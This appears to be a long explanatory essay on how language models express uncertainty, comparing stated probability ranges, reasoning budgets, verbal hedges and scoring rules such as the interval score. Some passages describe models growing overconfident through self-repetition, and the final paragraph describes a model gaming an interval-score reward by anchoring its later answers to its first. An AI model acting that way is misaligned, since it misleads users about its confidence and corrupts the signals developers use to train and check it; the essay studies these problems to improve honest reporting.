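Each method's score, called AUROC, is the chance that it assigns more uncertainty to a randomly chosen wrong answer from the model than to a randomly chosen right one. A method that guesses scores 0.5, and one that always assigns more uncertainty to the wrong answer scores 1.

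| Model and questions | One number | Stated range | Ensemble of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, MMLU-Pro | 0.859 | 0.862 | 0.880 |
| GPT-5, MAQA | 0.758 | 0.771 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5, AmbigQA | 0.776 | 0.771 | 0.793 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MMLU-Pro | 0.733 | 0.786 | 0.747 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, MAQA | 0.689 | 0.730 | 0.698 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, AmbigQA | 0.669 | 0.713 | 0.598 |

Yang and colleagues compared ten methods. The stated range had the best average rank, 2.33, followed by the ensemble at 2.67, while the single number averaged 4.17. These ranks don't measure the size of the differences, and most of the range's advantage came from Gemini. With GPT-5, the range was ahead by 0.003 on MMLU-Pro, much less than the scores varied from run to run, and slightly behind on AmbigQA. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models, so these gaps may not hold for the current ones.

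Some of the benefit may also come from making the model consider alternatives. Another method asked for the four best answers with a probability for each, and used only the top answer's probability. Its average rank was 3.33, and it scored 0.873 on MMLU-Pro with GPT-5, beating the stated range. With Gemini, the stated range did better on all three collections, so asking for two numbers probably adds some benefit for some models.

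AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A model that gave a range 0.80 wide for every right answer and 0.81 wide for every wrong one would score a perfect 1, but its ranges would be useless to a doctor. Width also doesn't depend on where the range lies. A range of 0.1 to 0.2 is as narrow as one of 0.8 to 0.9, although it implies that the answer is probably wrong. The results therefore support using widths to decide which answers to check first. They don't establish whether answers with a stated range of 0.6 to 0.8 are right 60 to 80 per cent of the time, as a user would naturally assume.

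Another comparison suggests that at least the lower limits are not arbitrary. Yang and colleagues compared the answers the models chose on AmbigQA with those that several decision rules would select from the stated probabilities. The best match was picking the answer with the highest lower probability. This is a form of maximin, the cautious rule that led to staying at home in Pittarelli's beach example.

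### Bounds on what a model would write

Someone with access to a model's internal probabilities can get closer to guaranteed bounds. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so a program can calculate the probability that the model would write a given answer by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) use this to compute ranges. They train several variants of a model on the same data and record the probability each variant gives to each answer. The lowest and highest probabilities for an answer become the limits of its range. For open questions, the program can't write out every possible answer, so it adds the probability of the unwritten ones to the upper limits.

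The unwritten answers correspond to the medical program's unsolved subproblems. Suppose, with invented figures, that two variants give "Paris" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45, and "Lyon" 0.10 and 0.20. That leaves 0.30 and 0.35 for answers the program hasn't written yet, some of which might reword "Lyon". The upper limit for Lyon is the larger of 0.10 + 0.30 and 0.20 + 0.35, which is 0.55. The method commits to an answer only when its lower limit is above every rival's upper limit. The lower limit for Paris is 0.45, which is below Lyon's 0.55, so the method can't commit yet.

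Now suppose the program writes out more answers, none of them Lyon, until only 0.05 of the probability is unaccounted for in each variant. The upper limit for Lyon falls to 0.25. If no other answer can reach 0.45, the method commits to Paris. The further computing narrowed the range by accounting for more of the probability. Adding more variants can widen the range but never narrow it, because a new variant can only lower the minimum, raise the maximum, or leave them unchanged.

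These limits apply to what the variants would write, which may not be true. In tests of three small open models on multiple-choice questions, the method committed to an answer on 73 to 91 per cent of questions and was right on 89 to 98 per cent of those. When Manchingal and colleagues grouped answers by confidence, the ranges contained the actual share of right answers in 24 of 30 groups. That is good for a method without a calibration adjustment, but a guaranteed bound on the truth would not miss six times. The condition "given the model" mattered for a diagnostic network with the wrong disease rates, and it matters even more for a language model that may have learned something false.

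### Longer reasoning and misplaced confidence

In the letter puzzle, Yang and colleagues varied how many examples the model saw, but not how long it reasoned. The narrowing of its ranges is therefore evidence about missing information. The result doesn't show whether a range would narrow at a higher effort setting, or how often the range from a quick answer would contain the figure from a slow one.

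Longer reasoning does not always improve a model's answers. *BeyondBench* (2025) varied the reasoning budget on a set of easy algorithmic tasks. With more reasoning, GPT-5-nano's accuracy rose from 52 to 96 per cent, GPT-5's stayed near 97, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 90 to 88. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash predict labels attached to statements by the United Nations' climate panel. Its accuracy rose from 41.7 per cent without reasoning to 45.0 with a small budget, fell to 35.7 at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7 at the maximum of 24,576. The two Gemini models therefore did not behave as anytime algorithms on these tasks.

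A model can also stop reasoning too soon and still give an answer that looks finished. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers blocked the marker that ends a model's reasoning, which forced the model to continue. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 50 to 57 per cent.

A model's confidence may rise during reasoning even when its accuracy does not. In a small experiment, *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) had models repeatedly reason through and answer questions about images, with all their earlier reasoning and answers still in view. After one repetition, the probability they gave to their own answers was almost 1, although they were no more accurate. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) similarly hypothesizes that long reasoning makes a model's account more consistent with itself, which leads the model to state more confidence,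 whether in words or figures. If that is right, a stated range could shrink because the model has repeated itself, whereas the medical program's range narrowed only when the program solved a subproblem.

The averaging rule provides one test for this problem. With it, He and colleagues found that a model's starting belief often predicted which way the belief would move as the model reasoned. Telling models to think critically made little difference, with an average slope of 0.072 with the instruction and 0.075 without it. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied the same kind of test to models choosing biochemical experiments and found no such entrenchment. The models seemed to replace most of their initial belief at the first update. Both results may be right, because the models in the biochemical study received new data, while those in He's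 study had only their own reasoning. An adviser could therefore respond well to new evidence but badly to its own unfinished reasoning.

### Forecasting what more reasoning would do

A chatbot can't calculate how wide its probability range will be after more computation, as the medical program could, but it might learn to predict how useful more reasoning would be. Researchers have mostly tried to predict the chance that a model's answer will be right after a given amount of further work. That is different from predicting how much the further work would change the model's probability for a fixed claim.

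Before computing the digit of pi, an adviser gives "even" a probability of 0.5, and by the averaging rule it should expect that probability to average 0.5 afterwards. If it has to answer "even" or "odd" now, it has a 0.5 chance of being right, but once it has computed the digit, that chance will be 1. The adviser can therefore consistently expect its answers to improve without expecting its credence in "even" to go up.

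Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-FORC* that current models cannot predict how much they would gain from more computation. They left the reasoning model itself unchanged and trained a small add-on that uses the model's internal activity to forecast its success rate for budgets of up to 8,192 more tokens. To create the training data, they cut off the model's reasoning at regular points, made it answer, and recorded how often it was right.

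The add-on's forecast can tell the program when to stop. Let R be the value of the best answer so far, ψ the forecast chance of being right after t more tokens, and λ the cost of each token to the user. The program continues if, for some t,

ψ(1 − R) − λt > 0.

Suppose the current answer has a 0.5 chance of being right, and 2,000 more tokens would raise the chance to 0.8. The gain is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If 1,000 tokens cost the user 0.1, the total cost is 0.2 and the program should continue. If they cost 0.25, the total is 0.5 and it should stop. The formula assumes that the program can keep its old answer, still worth 0.5, when the new one fails. A user who can't tell which answer is right and takes the new one gains only 0.3, which wouldn't change the decision here but could in a closer case.

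In tests on four sets of mathematics problems, the method cut one small model's token use by 26 per cent compared with fixed limits, at the same accuracy. The forecasts improved as the reasoning went on, but they were sometimes too optimistic, so the program kept working on problems the model was unlikely to solve. Zabounidis and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of the computing time in advance.

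In *Zero-Overhead Introspection for Adaptive Test-Time Compute*, Manvi, Hong and colleagues (2025) built the forecast into the model. At every token, the model also produces a probability for each combination of final success and remaining length. Forecasting the two together is useful because an attempt that is unlikely to succeed may still be worth finishing if it is nearly done. To save computing, the forecast uses parts of the model's output that are reserved and never printed as text.

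The researchers checked the opening forecasts of three small models against 256 completed runs per problem. On average, nearly half of the forecast probability was in the wrong place. This figure probably makes the forecasts look worse than they are, because they divide success and length into fine categories, and 256 runs only roughly estimate the true probabilities. At the end of a run, the models correctly judged whether their answer was right in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, and they identified 69 to 87 per cent of wrong answers.

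*CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence once before reasoning and once after. It treats the first figure as the probability that the model can solve the question, and the second as the probability that a particular answer is right. A developer could collect many such pairs to learn how much the stated confidence usually changes on a given type of question. Those data would be a reasonable basis for estimating the expected shift, although they would measure the change from no reasoning to a full attempt, not from one effort setting to the next.

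A model's internal activity may reveal more than the model states. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that a simple statistical test on that activity could predict the quality of a solution within the first few tokens of reasoning. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) asked four models to rate their confidence in answers to factual questions. The ratings helped to predict whether a model would later decline to answer, so they reflected something that guided its behaviour. But they separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the probabilities in the model's output, and the internal activity contained more information than either.

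None of these systems gives an ordinary user a statement like "I put this at 0.7, and at full effort I would expect my estimate to move by about 0.1". A developer could produce one without access to the model's internal activity by running the same questions at low and high effort and recording how far the estimates moved. The developer would need to update this record for each new model, and it would be least reliable for questions unlike the ones tested.

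### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says they should be calibrated and convey neither more nor less confidence than they have. They should also volunteer information that a user would want, and not create false impressions through technically true statements or misleading implications. OpenAI's Model Spec, in its 2025 versions, has a rule of thumb that a model should express uncertainty when doing so would, or should, affect what the user does. It also ranks a confident right answer above a hedged one, so it doesn't encourage caveats everywhere.

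An adviser that gives only "0.5" as its probability for the 87,653rd digit of pi is calibrated, but it falsely implies that it can do no better, which conflicts with Anthropic's rule about misleading implications. The same answer for the 10^100th digit would mislead nobody, because no available amount of computing would improve it.

Whether a single number breaks these rules therefore depends on whether more computation could change the user's decision. Suppose a chatbot running at low effort estimates a 0.7 chance that a treatment will work, and the patient would refuse the treatment if the chance were below 0.6. If full effort would probably leave the estimate near 0.7, the number alone is enough for the patient to decide. If there is a serious chance that full effort would bring the estimate below 0.6, not telling the patient so conflicts with OpenAI's rule of thumb and arguably with Anthropic's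 rule about volunteering information.

The chatbot usually can't determine which case applies. It can still report truthfully that it answered at low effort and has no good estimate of how much a longer attempt would change the figure. Making up a range to appear candid would be worse than giving the bare number. If the chatbot has only a rough guess, an output that the chance "must lie between 0.65 and 0.75" falsely implies that it has proved those limits.

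### What models mean by "likely"

In conversation, most chatbots express uncertainty in words instead of numbers. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to turn 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", into numbers from 0 to 100, and compared the results with a summary of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did and gave almost exactly the same numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They tended to give the other expressions, including "unlikely" and "improbable", higher numbers than people did. The largest gap was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people.

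People also disagree about what "possible" means. Some take it to mean a chance near zero and others a chance near 50 per cent, so no single number would suit every listener.

Knowing what number a model attaches to a word doesn't tell us when the model uses it. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human ratings of 115 expressions and compared them with how models used such words in their answers. The models often used "possible" when they were considerably more certain than a person using the word would be. Duan and colleagues then made a scale for each model, based on how often its answers were right when it used each word. Such a scale could help a program interpret a chatbot's answers, but a person will still interpret "possible" the way people normally use it.

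Earlier experiments had found that models' hedges were often uninformative. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) reported that most models, including GPT-5, expressed their confidence poorly in words, though careful instructions helped. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) measured how well three small models' hedges matched the variation in their answers when they were asked the same question repeatedly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0.5 means no relation, the models scored 0.52 or 0.53. Asking them to express uncertainty raised the scores to between 0.55 and 0.59, and further training raised them to as much as 0.79.

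Even when "likely" matches the probability well, a user deciding whether to wait can't tell from the word whether more reasoning could change the estimate. A chatbot could use it for a finished calculation that came to 0.7, or for a first impression that another minute of reasoning might reverse. "Likely, but I haven't worked it through" is vague about the probability, but it shows the user that more reasoning might be worthwhile.

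## Whether an honest range can be rewarded

Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain tomorrow lies between 0.6 and 0.8 and has no honest way to narrow it. A developer can use written rules to ask an adviser for such a range, but developers also train models on scores. If "70 per cent" scores better than "60 to 80 per cent", training will favour the single number despite those rules. In *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts*, Singh, Chau and Muandet (2025) use a forecaster with this range as an example and prove that no ordinary scoring rule favours the honest report.

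### Why honesty pays for a single number

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its real belief. The rule is strictly proper if the forecaster expects every other report to do worse. The Brier score, also called the quadratic score, is strictly proper. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and reports q, the expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

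The report does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is 0 only when q = p. Someone who believes the probability is 0.7 expects a penalty of 0.21 for reporting 0.7, 0.22 for reporting 0.6 or 0.8, and 0.25 for reporting 0.9.

Other reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the penalty were the distance between the report and the outcome, the same person would expect a penalty of 0.7(1 − q) + 0.3q = 0.7 − 0.4q, and would do best to claim that rain was certain. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, in *Scoring imprecise credences*, describe a similar problem with betting odds. Bookmakers ask more for a bet than they think it is worth, and gamblers look for bargains, so we can't infer what either side believes from its prices. Bruno de Finetti, a founder of the theory of personal probability, showed that Brier's score avoids this problem.

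The method also works on language models. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares models trained with five different scoring rules on 965 new questions. All five had better Brier scores than the model they started from. The models trained on the Brier score and on a logarithmic score each did best on the measure used to train them.

A developer might worry that a model would learn to give answers it knows are wrong, with a confidence of 0, because it can easily score well that way. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) avoids this by giving a point for a right answer and subtracting the Brier penalty for the stated confidence. If the model honestly reports a confidence of p, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², so it scores best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

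### Why no score singles out the true range

A forecaster who believes only that the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.8 can't rank the reports this way. The table gives the expected Brier penalty for four reports if the chance is 0.6 and if it is 0.8. The last row scores the range itself by one simple method, averaging the penalties for its two ends.

| Report | If the chance of rain is 0.6 | If the chance of rain is 0.8 |
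|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.18 |

A single number that does better at 0.6 does worse at 0.8, and the forecaster has no view about which column applies. The honest range does worse than 0.7 in both columns. A discount of 0.01 for ranges of this width would remove that disadvantage, but then someone who firmly believes 0.7 could report the range and score just as well. With a larger discount, that person would score better by reporting the range.

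Singh and colleagues prove that every such repair fails. They call a scoring rule proper for ranges if the honest report has at least as high an expected score as any other report at every probability in the forecaster's range. The rule is strictly proper if the honest report also has a higher expected score than each alternative at one or more of those probabilities.

Under a rule that is proper in this sense, someone who knows nothing about the weather must do at least as well by honestly reporting "0 to 1" as by reporting "0.7", whatever the chance of rain. When the chance is 0.7, someone who firmly believes that it is must do at least as well by reporting "0.7" as by reporting "0 to 1". The two reports must therefore tie at 0.7. Each report's expected score is an average of its scores for rain and for a dry day, weighted by the chance of rain, so plotting it against that chance gives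 a straight line. The line for "0.7" is never above the line for "0 to 1" but touches it partway along, so the two lines must be the same.

The same argument applies to "0.6 to 0.8" and to every other range. A proper rule must therefore give all these reports the same score once the weather is known, so it provides no reason to tell the truth. (The rule could still punish someone who reports exactly 0 or 1 and is wrong, but this doesn't help with ranges.)

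Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2011), in *Forecasting with Imprecise Probabilities*, had already shown that no real-valued strictly proper score exists for a lower and an upper probability. They also considered forecasters who follow maximin, the rule that kept the cautious person at home in the beach example. Under the ordinary Brier score, such a forecaster would report 0.6, because the worst figure for that report in the table, 0.24, is lower than the worst figure for any other report. Someone who hears "0.6" can't tell whether the forecaster believes it or chose it out of caution.

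Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler prove a related result, that any plausible measure of accuracy must treat a range as if it were one number inside it. If the range from 0.6 to 0.8 always scored worse than 0.7, the forecaster should switch to 0.7, and if it always scored better, nobody should hold a belief of exactly 0.7. If a measure treats each range as its midpoint, "0 to 1" and "0.5" get the same score whatever happens. Allowing infinite penalties does not avoid this result, and allowing sudden jumps in the score would avoid it only if the score jumped almost everywhere.

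The philosopher Miriam Schoenfield concluded from a similar theorem that accuracy gives no reason to prefer a range to a number. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler agree, but they think the case for ranges never depended on accuracy. One person has tossed a coin dozens of times and found it fair, while another has never seen it. Both might say 0.5 and be equally accurate about the next toss, but a range lets the second person show how little evidence they have. That seems right, and it applies to an adviser's unfinished work too. A score based only on whether it rains can't reward an adviser for disclosing how much of the calculation it left undone.

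### Telling the forecaster how the range will be used

Singh and colleagues attribute the impossibility to the forecaster's indecision, which the user of the forecast can resolve. In their scheme, the user announces beforehand how they will turn a range into an action, and the forecaster receives a fixed fee plus a share of the user's payoff.

Announcing one definite method for acting on a range isn't enough to reward honest ranges over other reports. If the user always acts on the midpoint, an adviser earns as much by reporting "0.7" as "0.6 to 0.8". In a simulation with a true range of 0.4 to 0.6, Singh and colleagues found that reporting 0.5 did as well as reporting the honest range when the user acted on the midpoint. When the user planned for the worst case, some other ranges did as well as the honest one.

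They therefore have the user choose a method by lottery and disclose only the odds in advance. After receiving the report, the user draws a weight from 0 to 1 and acts on that point of the range, with 0 meaning the lower limit and 1 the upper. In the rain example, the forecaster applies the same weight λ to its own belief and gets 0.6 + 0.2λ. It does best if the user acts on that figure too, which it can ensure for every possible weight only by reporting both limits truthfully. If the user's payoff follows the Brier score and all weights are equally likely, reporting either 0.7 or a range of 0.5 to 0.9 adds about 0.0033 to the expected penalty, so the forecaster has a small incentive to report the true range.

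The scheme works only if the user's payoffs give every probability its own best action, and most ordinary decisions aren't like that. In the beach example, a user who hears any range entirely above 0.5 stays at home, so an adviser with a share of that payoff would earn the same for "0.6 to 0.8" as for "0.7 to 0.9". The user must also be prepared to act on either end of the range. A doctor with a treatment threshold of 0.7 and a reported range of 0.53 to 0.83 would ventilate the patient in about 43 per cent of draws, and no hospital should make that decision by lottery. A developer could run the lottery on practice forecasts during training, but Singh and colleagues leave machine learning to future work. *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?* (2026) describes their work as mainly theoretical, without a full procedure for finding out a user's attitude.

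The scheme has a more basic problem with stopped calculations. It rewards a range only if the forecaster has no single belief. A forecaster with a best estimate does best under the lottery by reporting that number alone. If the medical program has guaranteed bounds of 0.53 and 0.83 and a best estimate of 0.68, the scheme would reward it for leaving out the bounds.

### Comparing a range with the finished result

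Tomorrow we can see whether it rained, but not whether the chance of rain was 0.6 or 0.8. An unfinished calculation is different because someone can finish it and get the figure the range was meant to contain.

A useful score must penalize wide ranges. If it only counted how often the ranges contain the result, an adviser could always succeed by reporting "0 to 1", which contains every probability. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) points out the same weakness in a calibration test for ranges. A forecaster who reports 0.6 to 0.8 on ten days passes if it rains on six to eight of them, but one who reports 0 to 1 every day passes whatever happens.

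The interval score, which Robert Winkler proposed in 1972, does this. For a range from L to U that should contain the result 80 per cent of the time, the score is

(U − L) + 10 × (distance by which the result misses the range),

and lower is better. The multiplier is 2 divided by the share of results that may fall outside, here 2/0.2 = 10. Suppose an adviser states an 80 per cent range of 0.53 to 0.83. If the finished calculation gives 0.70, the score is the width, 0.30. If it gives 0.88, the result misses by 0.05 and the score is 0.30 + 10 × 0.05 = 0.80. *FinBench* (2026), which uses the score for financial forecasts, says that it penalises "cowardice" in wide ranges and "recklessness" in narrow ones that miss.

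The multiplier makes an honest range the adviser's best choice. Raising the upper limit by 0.01 adds 0.01 to the width, but reduces the penalty for a miss by 0.10 if the result is above the new limit. This is worthwhile if the adviser thinks the chance of a result above the limit is more than 10 per cent. The same applies to the lower limit, so the adviser does best by reporting a range that it thinks leaves a 10 per cent chance of a result on each side.

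The next table assumes that the adviser thinks every value from 0.53 to 0.83 is equally likely to be the result.

| Stated 80 per cent range | Width | Expected penalty for missing | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.53 to 0.83 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.56 to 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| 0.62 to 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 0.68 only | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the adviser here has a single distribution of belief about the result, which the two limits describe. An adviser that doesn't know how to weight the values between its bounds would again be unable to rank its reports, but records of finished calculations can supply the weights.

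They can also correct an adviser whose ranges are too narrow. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (*LLMs are Overconfident*, 2025) asked language models for ranges on questions such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania, with answers in powers of ten. Ranges that should have contained the answer 99 per cent of the time did so only about 65 per cent of the time. Asking for more certainty barely helped. GPT-4o mini's 90, 95 and 99 per cent ranges contained the answer 63, 59 and 64 per cent of the time.

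Epstein and colleagues then measured how far the true answers fell outside the ranges on a separate set of questions, and widened new ranges accordingly. This brought coverage close to the stated level and more than halved the average interval score at the 99 per cent level. The models were small and are now old, but the correction doesn't depend on the model. With 99 finished calculations and a target of 80 per cent, a developer would list the misses from smallest to largest and take the 80th. If that is 0.04, a new range of 0.60 to 0.75 becomes 0.56 to 0.79. The correction is reliable only if the new calculations resemble the old ones.

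A developer can finish a random one in a hundred calculations overnight, since finishing all of them would defeat the purpose of stopping early. The adviser still has an incentive to report an honest range as long as it can't tell which calculations will be finished. But if the developer drops those that take too long, the records will cover mainly the easier cases.

### Checking guaranteed bounds

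Guaranteed bounds don't need a score, because one result can refute them. If the medical program reports bounds of 0.53 and 0.83 and the finished calculation gives 0.88, the program contains an error. An 80 per cent range, by contrast, may be honest even if one result falls outside it.

Without finishing the calculation, a checker can also catch an adviser that widens its bounds to look cautious. Solving the same two subproblems again will produce the same limits, 0.53 and 0.83, so the checker would see that a report of "0.4 to 0.9" is too wide.

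Scoring guaranteed bounds as if they were statistical ranges would undervalue the guarantee. In tests of methods for estimating error, *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) reports a strict bound that always contained the true value but had an interval score above 10, where lower is better. The best valid statistical range scored 0.276 on one quantity and 0.026 on the other. An adviser trained on that score would learn to report statistical ranges instead of guaranteed bounds, even to a user who needs a guarantee.

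### Calculations that nobody finishes

Nobody will check an adviser's report by computing the 10^100th digit of pi or by working through a large enough medical network. For some calculations, a small random check can still reward an honest best estimate. *Rational proofs for quantum computing* (2018) summarises Azar and Micali's method for finding what share of an enormous number of inputs makes a formula true. A powerful server states the share to a client, who then tries one input at random and pays the server by Brier's rule. A server that knows the share expects to earn most by stating it.

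The same idea would work for the medical program if the checker knows the weights. The checker picks one subproblem at random, with probability equal to its weight, solves it, and penalises the adviser by the squared distance between the reported figure and the answer. The average answer is the exact probability the full calculation would give, so the adviser minimises its expected penalty by reporting a single number, its best estimate of that probability. The method does not reward reporting a range.

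A longer run of the same program can also substitute for the finished result, but it may repeat the shorter run's mistake. If Rybka at depth 2 had reported a range of 6.74 to 6.80 for the drawn fortress, its score at depth 20 would have fallen within that range. The interval score would have been an excellent 0.06, although White had no winning advantage.

Language models can have the same problem. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) found that on two-thirds of questions, reasoning concentrated a model's probability on the answer it already favoured. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points on questions like those in training. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks cases in which longer reasoning changed a correct answer to a wrong one.

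Longer runs correct some mistakes even after an answer seems settled. *VERS* (2026) stopped a model once it had given the same answer at four checks in a row. That answer was right 39.5 per cent of the time, 13.7 points less than when the model was allowed to continue. Most of the loss came from not letting the model write a proper final answer. When the model stopped reasoning but could still write one, accuracy fell by only 3.9 points. A developer should therefore score ranges against known answers where possible, and use longer runs mainly where no answer is known.

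### Training models to predict their later answers

Some developers already include the quality of a range in a model's reward. *Can Tabular Foundation Models Amortize Statistical Inference?* (2026) uses the interval score to reward models that analyse tables of data, along with separate measures of how wide the ranges are and how often they contain the true value. *Reinforcement Learning over Predictive Distributions for LLM Regression* (2026) rewards a language model for the whole spread of its numerical answers to a question. After this training, the spread matched the model's errors better than after ordinary fine-tuning or a reward based on squared error. Both papers deal with uncertainty about the truth, not about what the same model would conclude after more work.

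*CALIBER* comes closer by training a model to predict how well its own longer runs will do. It compares the confidence the model states before reasoning with the share of several full attempts that succeed. *Distributional Process Reward Models* (2026) uses partly finished reasoning on mathematics problems to predict a distribution for the chance of eventual success, rather than a single figure.

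Models can also predict their later answers to some extent without special training. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that simple classifiers reading a model's internal activity before it reasoned predicted its eventual choice better than chance on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) similarly estimates, before a model writes any answer, the spread of numbers it would give.

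In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could put such predictions into words. They gave models ethical dilemmas with two options, let them reason, and averaged the resulting probabilities over ten runs. They also asked the models to respond without reasoning, either by answering the dilemma or by predicting what they would choose after reasoning. GPT-5.2's predictions were much closer to its average probabilities after reasoning than its immediate answers were.

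This is promising for an adviser that has to stop early. By the averaging rule, it also suggests that GPT-5.2's immediate answers weren't its best estimates, if its later reasoning can be trusted. The experiment doesn't show whether it can, because the dilemmas had no agreed right answers.

A developer could build on this by asking a model at low effort for an 80 per cent range for its full-effort estimate, running it again at full effort, and using the interval score to grade the range against the result. But the model could earn a good score by keeping its later answer close to its first one. He and colleagues found that models already tend to do this without any reward for it. To avoid encouraging this, the developer should take the full-effort answers from a copy of the model that the reward can't change.
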